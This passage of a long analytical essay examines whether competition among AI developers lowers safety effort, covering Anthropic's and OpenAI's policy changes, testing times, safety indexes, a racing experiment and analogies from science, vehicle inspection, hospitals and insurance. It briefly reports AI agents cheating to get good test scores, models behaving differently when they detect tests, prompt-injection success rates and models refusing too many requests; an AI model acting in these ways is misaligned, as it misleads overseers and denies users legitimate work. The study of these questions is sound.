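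A firm can also start the sequence by mistake. Suppose C's safeguards still stop 90% of attempts, but A believes they stop only 70%. If A then loosens its own safeguards to 80%, the total rises from 300 to 400, even though no rival had loosened its safeguards. Williams and colleagues think such mistakes are likely, because companies keep some safeguards confidential and a model's behaviour may not reveal them all. Developers can find it hard to assess even their own models. Anthropic was not certain whether Claude Opus 4 had passed a threshold when it released the model in 2025.

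Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. European transport regulation does use comparisons, but it requires a new system to be at least as safe as the state of the art. In the example, A could go ahead because it was compared with the least careful firm, and a comparison with good existing practice would have stopped it.

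### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for its new policy. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed the quick biology tests, but this wasn't enough to show that the risk was high, and longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had appeared. Second, governments had acted slowly and prioritised competitiveness. Third, a company acting alone might be unable to build the strongest safeguards, such as protection against theft by the most capable states.

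A company with no rivals would have faced the first and third difficulties too. But in the policy itself, Anthropic says it made the change because of a collective action problem, since the total risk depends on several developers. Competition was one stated reason among several. Anthropic also said its existing safeguards had come at a reasonable cost, which suggests it was preparing for a future disadvantage more than escaping a present one.

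The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Some have concluded that safety promises from any lab are worthless. He also asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. The Wall Street Journal blamed competitive pressure for the policy change, an explanation he considers oversimplified but not wrong.

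Anthropic can partly answer the charge by pointing to its old footnote, where it had warned from October 2024 that it might lower its safeguards if a rival fell short. But it changed the policy before the situation it feared had arisen. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call the change the policy's most significant update yet. Previously, Anthropic would pause unless it invoked an exception, but now it can carry on unless one of the two promises to delay applies.

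In a stag hunt, a promise that depends on what others do can still be useful, because it gives rivals a reason to take care. But rivals have to believe the promise, and they may be less likely to believe a company that has just withdrawn an earlier one.

By July 2026, Anthropic had left more room for caution by stating in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other situations too. This is not a firm commitment, but Anthropic later disclosed that it had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns.

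OpenAI is changing its rules as well. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it disclosed preliminary evidence that its Astra model might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's 2025 framework required it to halt development of any model that met this threshold until it had specified strong enough safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI also made new monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which requires roughly 20% more computing power.

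OpenAI took these stricter measures even though Anthropic saw no need for a similar pause, which is the opposite of what happens in the three-firm example. But a company that can rewrite its rules to make them stricter can also loosen them that way, without having to confirm anything about a rival first.

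## Testing time, staff and money spent on safety

A developer's written rules show what it would allow itself to do if a rival were careless. Judging whether competition has already made developers less careful requires knowing how much testing time, staff and money they put into safety, and they disclose only some of that.

### What to measure

An outsider could measure the money, staff and computing power a developer devotes to safety, either as amounts or as shares of the company's totals. Testing time is the number of days testers have with a model before its release. It is a poor guide on its own, because testers may receive an early version that the developer keeps changing, or may lack the access they need to find the worst behaviour.

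Labs publish more about their test results than about their spending. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe their tests in system cards or model cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic has published its total computing costs, but not how they were divided between uses. The survey behind the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) has six questions on outside testing before release and nine on safety practices, frameworks and teams. Five of the nine companies in the index answered it, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not.

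### From months to days

Most of the public evidence on testing time concerns OpenAI. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week that spring to meet a launch date set by its leaders. Staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

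OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May, the day before Google's annual developer conference. For this launch, unlike those of browser agents, insiders said that a fixed date had shortened the tests. It is less certain that OpenAI's leaders chose the date because of Google.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was now giving staff and outside testers only days to examine new models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) notes that the newspaper's sources were eight people familiar with the tests. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that GPT-4's testers had six months, and that a current tester called the push "reckless".

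OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated tests had made its safety testing faster. When Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, asked about the newspaper's story, a company spokesperson pointed to the updated Preparedness Framework. That document describes the tests OpenAI plans to run, but not how long testers had with any particular model.

Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) and Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* both relayed the Financial Times story, so they don't add to its eight sources.

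Readers can easily draw false statistics from reports like this. A drop from six months to six days is a 97% cut, but that figure would compare the longest testing period in the story with one of the shortest, for very different models. A claim that labs have cut testing time or safety budgets by some percentage is of little use unless it includes the models, the dates and who did the counting.

Less time per model can also go with more testing overall. Suppose that a lab releases one model a year and later releases twelve, with a larger team of testers (the numbers are invented):

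| | Models a year | Days per model | Testers | Person-days per model | Person-days a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 180 | 10 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| After | 12 | 10 | 40 | 400 | 4,800 |

Each model now gets 78% less testing, but the lab does more than twice as much testing in a year. The yearly total is a fair measure if each model is a small step from the last, because much of the earlier testing still applies. But if one model suddenly acquires a dangerous skill, the lab has only the ten days it spends testing that model to find it.

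For 2026 there is more evidence about who tested models than about how long they had. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the US government's request, to allow time to assess its capabilities. OpenAI launched it publicly on 9 July. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their cyber capabilities. By November OpenAI had also taken on outside evaluators whom the blogger Mowshowitz, in *AI #195*, describes as "somewhat embedded". Outsiders were therefore getting more access in some cases, though some of the pressure for this came from the government.

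### What a day of testing is worth

Bengio and colleagues warn that it has become harder to test models reliably before release. Models more often distinguish tests from real use and behave differently, or exploit loopholes in the tests, so a lab could miss a dangerous capability.

A lab may then need more testing time to stay as safe as it was. In the earlier example, each week of testing removed a fifth of the remaining risk, so four weeks would reduce a 10% risk to 4.1%. If each week removed only a tenth, four weeks would leave a risk of 6.6%, and the lab would need more than eight weeks to reach 4.1%. A lab that kept its testing time constant would therefore be taking more risk, even though it had not cut its testing.

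Anthropic warns in its prospectus that some capabilities may become known only after release, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026). Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this one doesn't show that Anthropic tests too little.

Tests sometimes change what a lab does. Bengio and colleagues write that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The Financial Times reported in the same year that OpenAI had shortened its testing periods.

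Another approach is to test the finished models rather than measure the effort that went into them. Most public data on model safety comes from developers' own tests, but in December 2026 the safety start-up Gray Swan launched a tracker with 17 independent tests, described in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One test measures how often an agent cheats to get a good score. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, compared with 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. On prompt injection, however, two of Google's larger Gemini 4 models did best. Attackers succeeded against them less than 3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for an open-weight model from Nvidia.

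OpenAI and Anthropic compete closely, yet their agents cheat least. This suggests that rivalry does not reduce every kind of safety effort, but this kind produces honest results, which customers will pay for. According to the tracker, safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, which customers have less reason to pay for, also weaken when an attacker keeps trying.

### Late reports and missing ones

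Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card in August.

When a model's card is published late, outsiders can't check the tests before people start using the model, though the tests may still have been done on time. A company in a hurry might well leave the card until after the launch, but no American law at the time set a deadline for it, so a company without rivals could have done the same.

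*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 for how much they disclose about their models, including training data, computing power and monitoring after release. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, close to the 37 of 2023, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026).

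Some of this fall comes from changes in the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) used stricter criteria for several indicators and included four companies that had not been scored before. Two of them, xAI and Midjourney, got only 14 points each, and without them the average would have been about 45. The stricter criteria probably explain some of the rest of the fall, but it isn't clear how much is due to companies becoming more secretive.

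The scores also don't closely match how much competition a company faces. IBM and Midjourney, which makes pictures, are not racing to build the most capable model, yet IBM got 95 points and Midjourney tied with xAI for last place. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were in the middle. Rivalry could make labs secretive, but IBM's score could also reflect its customers, large organisations that expect thorough documentation.

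A low score is also weak evidence of poor safety work, because the index measures only what a company discloses. Anthropic did not submit its own report, so the researchers prepared one, as they did for xAI and DeepSeek. Yet the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Anthropic a B+ for sharing information, the highest grade in that category.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also finds that frontier labs are disclosing less, and adds that independent tests do not always confirm what developers report. The finding on disclosure may not be separate evidence, since Stanford researchers also work on the transparency index.

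### Computing power and people

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged to give a new "superalignment" team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, spread over four years. The team would study how to control AI systems smarter than people. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune reported that month that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

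OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, though people often remember the pledge as a fifth of all its computing power. If the company had secured 100 units by then and had 1,000 units two years later, the pledge would have equalled 20 units, or 2% of the later total.

Leike said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Rivals made those products more urgent, but serving ChatGPT's many customers also took chips that safety research needed, and a monopolist would have wanted to serve those customers too. Office politics may also have affected Sutskever's team, because he had taken part in the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023.

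Other safety staff left later. Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on cooperation between developers, left OpenAI in October 2024, and the company disbanded the team he had advised on readiness for AGI. In 2025 the newsletter Obsolete learned that the Safety Advisory Group had been under new leadership for two months. A former employee told the newsletter that safety procedures were so compartmentalised that "I could never really tell what we had promised". This account is a reason to treat outside estimates of OpenAI's safety effort with a good deal of caution.

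Departures are a poor measure of safety staffing because journalists report resignations much more often than new hires. A team could lose several well-known people and still grow.

There are also signs that labs are adding staff. In 2026 Anthropic moved roughly 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Judging how much this added to safety would require knowing how long they stayed and how many people already did such work. Anthropic would also have had a commercial reason for part of the move, because customers pay for reliability and privacy.

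### A smaller share of a bigger budget

A company's spending can rise even as it falls as a share of revenue. Anthropic spent $2.33 billion on computing in the first half of 2025 and $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, but its computing costs fell from 201% of revenue to 55% because revenue grew even faster, The Indian Express reports.

The same thing could happen to safety spending. Suppose that a lab starts with a budget of $10 billion and spends a tenth of it on safety. Competition then brings in investors and the budget grows to $40 billion, but safety gets only a twentieth. Without rivals, the budget would have grown to $15 billion and safety would have kept its tenth. Suppose also that every $10 billion of capability work creates a need for $1 billion of safety work. (All these numbers are invented.)

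| $ billion | Capability | Safety | Safety's share | Safety work needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 9 | 1 | 10% | 0.9 |
| Later, with rivals | 38 | 2 | 5% | 3.8 |
| Later, without rivals | 13.5 | 1.5 | 10% | 1.35 |

The company has doubled its safety spending, although safety's share of total spending has halved. Competition has led it to spend $0.5 billion more on safety than it would without rivals. But it now does only about half of the safety work it needs, whereas without rivals it would have done slightly more than enough.

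The conclusion depends on the last column. If the lab needed the same $0.9 billion of safety work however capable its models were, it would have more than enough in every case. The unmeasured θ in the model by Jensen and colleagues plays a similar role. Even with complete spending figures, nobody could tell whether the labs spend enough without knowing how fast the need for safety work grows.

A company's audience may also affect how it describes its safety spending. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks that Anthropic's prospectus plays down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. He also notes that, according to the prospectus, Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it can't use AI to speed up its own AI research. Investors may want to hear that a company won't sacrifice too much profit, while regulators and worried customers want to hear the opposite, so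 neither kind of statement can replace accounts as evidence of what the company spends.

### Grades from outside

The Future of Life Institute's index is the broadest attempt to compare developers' safety practices. Seven experts read the evidence on 37 indicators and grade each company in six areas, such as risk assessment and safety frameworks. They choose their own weights, and the institute publishes only the average of their grades. The evidence comes from public documents, news reports and the survey. The table compares the overall scores with those in the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), on a scale where 4.0 is an A and 2.0 is a C. Z.ai is Zhipu's international name.

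| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | Not in the index | 0.33 | No |

The average score for the eight companies in both editions fell from 1.56 to 1.39, almost entirely because of lower scores for xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai. The three leaders' scores hardly changed. OpenAI's grade dropped from C+ to C, but its score fell by only 0.03. The institute added two indicators between the editions, so small changes in score mean little.

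The four companies with the lowest scores are also the four that did not answer the survey. The reviewers may have marked some of them down because outsiders cannot see their safety work, although a company with good practices has an obvious reason to describe them. Mistral objected that the reviewers' approach penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add their own safety controls.

The reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their promises to pause, yet Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B−. Its new framework was more detailed and included commitments to outside audits, which may have outweighed the weakened promise. In risk assessment, the area closest to testing, Anthropic and OpenAI both fell from B to C+, although the institute praised OpenAI's outside testing.

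The institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risks, and Axios notes that several reviewers share its concerns. One of them, Stuart Russell, said the "capabilities race has become more extreme" and that companies had backed away from their commitments. Another, Robert Trager, co-wrote two of the racing models discussed earlier. Their expertise is a good reason to take the grades seriously, but people who already think rivalry lowers standards are not ideal judges of whether it has done so, especially when their individual grades are confidential.

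The evidence for the summer edition ends on 3 June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face and before OpenAI's pauses. In early December the institute's website still listed that edition as its latest.

### Linking effort to competition

Neither index measures how much competition a company faces. To link competition to safety effort, a researcher would have to track the same measure of effort at several labs over time, then compare periods when a lab had a close rival with periods when it didn't. The number of days testers had with each model would be a good measure, as long as the researcher allowed for automation and for how much each model differed from the last.

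The government's request to Anthropic in 2026 offers a possible way to check whether weaker competition leads to longer testing. While Anthropic was restricting access to Fable 5, OpenAI faced weaker competition for a time and could have tested its next model for longer. But the government then asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 as well, so any extra testing might have resulted from that request instead.

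Broad trends can't replace such a comparison. Stanford HAI reports that the leading models have become nearly indistinguishable and that labs disclose less. Closer competition could have made the labs more secretive, but they also grew much larger and began to sell agents between 2024 and 2026, and either change could have had the same effect.

The index scores fit the racing models only loosely. In one version of the model by Armstrong and colleagues, weak teams take the most risks, and the largest falls in the index were at xAI and DeepSeek, which were behind the leaders. But Meta was also behind, and its score rose.

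Bengio and colleagues say that the pace of development can push developers to put speed ahead of managing risks, but this statement does not show how far companies have done so. In a foreword to their report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, writes that risk-management frameworks are still immature and have few quantitative benchmarks. So even if a study found a clear fall in testing or staffing, it would be hard to tell how much extra danger had resulted.

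## Evidence from experiments, science and other industries

Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for AI labs. But researchers have had volunteers compete in a simulated AI race, and economists have measured how rivalry affected the quality of work in science and several industries.

### A race between volunteers

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people paired online. Each person played a company racing against one other company. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

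In every round, players also earned 1 point each if both chose safe and 2 each if both chose unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player got 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a player who had chosen unsafe in every round, and proportionally lower for a player who had chosen it less often.

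Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data, and both failed. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but players chose the unsafe option about 56% of the time in both groups. They also expected people's choices in a separate gambling task to predict how often they chose the unsafe option, but found no link between the two.

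The rules help explain the first failure. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays safe, a player can win by playing unsafe in just one round. Even when the maximum risk of a setback is 90%, one unsafe round carries only a 10% risk, so the player earns 99 points on average, compared with 59 for staying safe and tying.

Players chose the unsafe option more often, 64% of the time, when the maximum risk was 10%. But the researchers added the 10% group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the group with a 60% maximum risk. Some of the difference in choices may therefore come from who took part.

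The results did not support the researchers' predictions, so they looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players tended to choose unsafe after their rival had done so. The odds of choosing unsafe were then about 1.8 times higher (coefficient 0.607), enough to raise an even chance to 65%. However, the type of analysis they had registered in advance, which allows for some pairs playing less safely than others throughout, gives odds only 1.3 times higher, and this result narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

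The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe. The result is barely significant (p = 0.048) and loses significance if the analysis leaves out each player's first move (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen unsafe, the estimated effect is reversed, with those ahead more likely to choose unsafe again.

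The experiment's main limitation is that every player had a rival, so it can't show whether competition made people act less safely. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they held competition constant, but still conclude that policy should focus on reducing competitive pressure. That may be good advice, but they didn't test it. Unsafe choices in the game also risked only the player's own earnings, whereas much of the concern about AI is about harm to outsiders.

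An earlier experiment by Tiokhin and Derex (2019), *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, did vary competition. Volunteers gathered evidence before guessing an answer, and those who faced a competitor gathered less evidence and guessed less accurately. The stakes were small and nobody's safety was involved, but this is direct evidence that a rival can make people hurry.

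### Scientists racing to publish

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit. Teams deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that records dates and scores every structure for quality. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used these records to study about 20,000 structures, each the first of its kind.

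They measured three things:

- **Competition:** whether a second team had already deposited the same protein when the first team's structure became public.
- **Speed:** the time between collecting the X-ray data and depositing the finished structure.
- **Quality:** an index of how detailed the data are, how well the model fits them and how many physically unlikely angles it contains.

The archive shows only races in which both teams nearly finished, so Hill and Stein mostly compared proteins by how attractive they looked beforehand. They used facts known at the start, such as the organism and the number of earlier papers on the protein, to predict how often other scientists would cite each structure. They then compared a structure at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with one at the 10th.

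The more attractive proteins were about 60% more likely to be in a race (roughly 10% compared with 6%). Teams finished these structures more than two months sooner, compared with an average of about 21 months, but the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. In a bell-shaped distribution, that would move a structure from the middle to about the 25th percentile.

Hill and Stein tested whether work on attractive proteins suffers because those proteins are harder to solve. Controlling for the size of the molecule made little difference to the results. They also looked at publicly funded structural-genomics groups, whose task is to deposit a wide variety of structures. These scientists have less reason to race, since only about 20% of their structures ever appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of other scientists' structures. Their work on attractive proteins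 suffered less than other scientists' work did, though it should have suffered just as much if difficulty were the explanation.

Hill and Stein ran a survey experiment with researchers in several fields, randomly varying how competitive a project seemed. The researchers said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks when competition was strong.

The evidence on speed is weaker than the evidence on quality. When Hill and Stein compare structures from the same lab leader, the quality gap is still about half a standard deviation, but the time gap shrinks to about six weeks and is no longer statistically significant. Their measure of time also excludes the time spent growing protein crystals, which can take longest, so teams may have hurried at a stage the archive doesn't record.

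The reward for being first doesn't have to be huge to have this effect. In a companion paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), Hill and Stein found that these races are not winner-take-all, and that losing one made a team only 2.6% less likely to publish.

This is probably the best evidence from outside AI that a race to be first lowers quality. Later teams recovered most of the lost quality by working out the same protein structures again, which Hill and Stein estimate has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. An AI developer can also improve a rushed model later, but it can't undo a break-in its agents have already committed.

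### Inspectors who want to keep their customers

In many countries, drivers choose which private garage tests their car's emissions. A driver usually wants to pass, while the people who breathe the exhaust have no say in the choice. A garage that fails too many cars may therefore lose business to a more lenient one.

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million vehicle tests at more than 11,000 facilities in New York. Facilities with more competitors passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. The effect on pass rates was small. One more competitor within 0.2 miles raised New York's 93% pass rate by less than 0.1 percentage points, according to *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, a later study of Chile by Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026).

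In Chile the effect was much larger. The government decides how many firms may test cars in each area and sets their prices through public tenders. About half the areas have only one firm. When a competitor arrived, the chance that an older car would pass at the existing firm rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for emissions alone rose from 90% to about 95%, so the firm failed half as many polluting cars. Pass rates began rising at least six months before the competitor opened, which suggests that firms were already building a reputation for being easy.

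The first competitor made the most difference, and later ones added little. This may explain the tiny effect in New York, where nearly every garage already had rivals. If AI works the same way, removing one lab from a crowded field would do little to make the others more careful.

Barahona and colleagues describe the Chilean firms as facing a coordination problem, much like the stag hunt. Two firms split the same drivers between them whether both are strict or both are lenient. Leniency puts their licences at risk, so both would do better if both were strict. But they became lenient as soon as they had to compete.

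Air pollution also rose by about 20% after a competitor arrived. More cars may have caused some of this increase, because the government mostly added firms where the number of cars was growing. There was no detectable effect on road accidents. Drivers may have learned about bad brakes even when their car passed, and they had good reason to get them fixed.

Carmakers have cheated on emissions too. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that linked fiercer competition among carmakers to more cheating. Again, buyers had little reason to care about emissions that mainly harmed other people.

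### Airlines and hospitals

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) studied 35 large US airlines between 1957 and 1986 and found that less profitable ones had more accidents and incidents, especially among smaller carriers. This suggests that finances affect safety even though airlines have strong reasons to avoid crashes, which destroy planes, bring lawsuits and frighten away passengers. Competition could therefore make flying more dangerous by reducing profits. But Rose did not measure how many rivals each airline had, and bad management might cause both low profits and more accidents.

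Competition between English hospitals seems to have had opposite effects in two periods. In the 1990s, hospitals competed for contracts and negotiated prices with the public bodies that paid for care. Waiting times were easy to see, but death rates were not public. Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008), in *Competition and Quality*, found that hospitals facing more competition had shorter waits but more deaths among heart-attack patients.

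From 2006, patients could choose their hospital, the government fixed the price of each treatment, and more information about quality became available. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) found that death rates then fell more, without higher costs, where patients had more hospitals to choose from. The two periods also differed in other ways, so the studies can't show how much of the reversal came from fixed prices and how much from better information.

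### What decides the direction

| Setting | What can buyers see? | Who suffers from poor quality? | Is the price fixed? | What came with more competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural biology | Quality scores, but credit depends heavily on being first | Later researchers | There is no price | Lower quality |
| Vehicle tests in Chile | Whether the car passed | Mostly people who breathe the air | Yes | More false passes |
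| English hospitals, 1990s | Waiting times but not death rates | Patients | No | Shorter waits, more deaths |
| English hospitals after 2006 | More about quality | Patients | Yes | Fewer deaths |

Prices were fixed for both the hospitals that improved and the vehicle tests that got worse. When a firm can't attract customers by charging less, it has to offer more of something else they want, such as a better chance of survival for hospital patients or of a pass for drivers. A fixed price therefore strengthens competition over whatever buyers care about, which can make outcomes better or worse.

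The effects of the other two conditions are clearer. Competition is more likely to improve quality when buyers can see the quality and would suffer without it. If either condition fails, a firm can cut quality without losing customers, and may even gain some.

A business that buys an AI agent is like a hospital patient if the agent might delete the business's own files, because the business itself would be harmed. If the agent might break into someone else's network, the business is more like a Chilean driver, because the harm would fall on other people. The same model can therefore become safer for its users and more dangerous for everyone else.

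AI prices are not fixed, so a lab can compete by charging less instead of loosening its safeguards. But lower prices reduce profits, and Rose's study of airlines suggests that a company short of money may take less care. This is a greater concern for OpenAI, which lost more than it earned in the third quarter of 2026, than for Google, which can pay for AI with money from its other businesses.

### Does safety sell?

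*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models the case in which the market should work best. Several firms rent the same AI model from one developer and use it to serve their customers. In Tsoy's example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbots might give travellers bad legal advice. If that happens, the agency's reputation suffers or it pays a fine, so it has a reason to pay for safety. Both the agencies and the developer can make accidents rarer by collecting more training data.

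An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. The agencies therefore spend more on safety than they would if they coordinated to maximise their joint profit. If there are three agencies, their services are close substitutes (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1), and doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents, Tsoy's formulas imply that the agencies use about 1.5 times as much safety data as would maximise the industry's profit. This is almost exactly the best amount for the agencies, the developer and the customers combined, leaving aside any harm to customers that the agencies don't pay for.

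However, more competitors don't always make each firm safer. With the same values, going from two agencies to five reduces each agency's safety data by about a fifth, unless the developer makes up the difference. Each of the five has fewer sales, so it gains less from avoiding accidents.

The developer may spend too little on safety because it has to bargain with the agencies over fees. Suppose a safer model would save the agencies $10 million in total, and the developer could collect half of that through higher fees. The developer would not spend $7 million on the improvement, even though the agencies together would have been willing to pay that much.

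Tsoy's model is of little use for understanding a race between developers. He discusses competition between developers only informally, in an appendix, where he suggests that it would lower their fees without changing their safety spending. Nobody in his model gains by releasing first. He also leaves out catastrophic risks and concentrates on common faults, such as offensive language or bad advice, that more training data can reduce. For those faults, his results are a good reason to think that safer products sell better.

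Tsoy also considers making the developer liable for accidents. If a regulator only moved part of the existing liability from the agencies to the developer, safety would stay the same, because the developer would charge higher fees to cover it. Adding new liability would increase safety spending if training could prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise, the extra cost would mainly make the product less profitable, and safety spending could fall.

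### Anthropic's race to the top

Anthropic argues that competition can also raise standards, in what it calls a "race to the top". If one lab shows that a safer model is practical and that customers want it, others will have to match it to keep their customers, staff and reputation. On this view, a careful lab does more good by competing at the frontier than by staying out.

Rivalry may have encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to publish safety frameworks after Anthropic did. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind published its own framework in May 2024. But the companies also faced pressure from the British government, which had asked leading labs to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023.

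The argument depends on labs copying each other, which can also make things worse. If the pattern in the race experiment reflects real imitation, a rival's safe choices would encourage labs to act safely, and its unsafe choices would encourage them to take risks. Anthropic has promised to match a competitor's better safeguard only if it can do so at a similar or lower cost. Labs are therefore more likely to copy a cheap and visible measure, such as publishing a framework, than an expensive one, such as protecting model weights from a government.

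A careful lab at the frontier also adds a competitor. In Gan's model, going from two labs to three or four makes a catastrophe more likely, so the lab's good example would have to reduce the risk by more than its entry raises it. Nobody has measured either effect for Anthropic.

### Customers, courts and insurers

Business customers are probably the strongest market force for safer AI. A bank or software company can test an agent on its own work before buying, and it bears the losses if the agent leaks data or invents results. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated least in the Gray Swan tracker, which is consistent with this.

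Anthropic also earned more than OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, which fits its claim that safety is good for business. But its customers also value its coding tools and have complained that its models refuse too many requests. The Pentagon even asked OpenAI for a tool that rarely refused. Customers seem willing to pay for an agent that does what they ask, but outsiders would call that only part of safety.

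Courts can make a company pay for harm that its customers didn't foresee. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about a discount for bereaved travellers. The airline argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot told him. As in Tsoy's model, the company that used the chatbot bore the cost. The case was easy to prove because the passenger had a record of the conversation and a clear financial loss. A person whose data leaked after an agent attacked another company might struggle to show which agent was responsible.

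Insurers could reward care in advance by charging less to cover safer agents, much as they already do for buildings with sprinklers. To set the discount, they need to know how often agents cause losses, but there are few past claims to learn from.

Insurers also rely on losses happening separately. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses for $1 million each, each with a 1% chance of a claim in any year. If the claims are independent, the insurer pays about $100 million a year and almost never more than $140 million. If all the businesses use the same AI model and one fault would affect them all, the average is the same, but there is a 1% chance of paying $10 billion at once. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers, including W. R. Berkley, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. Insurers that exclude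 these claims don't give customers a discount for reducing the risk.

### Rare harms that everyone shares

All these pressures are weakest when a harm is rare and falls on many people. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent used by 10,000 businesses has two faults, each of which would cost its developer $30 million a year to fix. The common fault costs each business $10,000 a year, or $100 million in total. The rare fault has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 billion disaster, which also averages $100 million a year, but only 1% of this harm would fall on the developer's customers.

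The developer fixes the common fault because customers would pay up to $100 million a year to be rid of it. They would pay only $1 million a year for the other repair, or $100 each, even if they fully understood the danger. The threat of lawsuits would not add enough to cover the repair's $30 million cost. If the developer could pay at most $2 billion before going bankrupt, avoiding a 1% annual chance of losing it all would be worth $20 million a year, bringing the total to $21 million.

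Competition doesn't create this problem, because a developer without rivals would have the same weak incentive. But if that developer's leaders cared about the public, they could pay for the repair out of profits. A developer with close rivals has lower profits, and passing on the cost would add $3,000 a year to each customer's bill for something the customer values at $100.

Developers would seldom learn of the mistake from experience, because one that left the rare fault unfixed would have a 90% chance of going ten years without a disaster. It would save $300 million over that time, and its agent would look as safe to customers as a more careful rival's.

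## Attempts to slow the race

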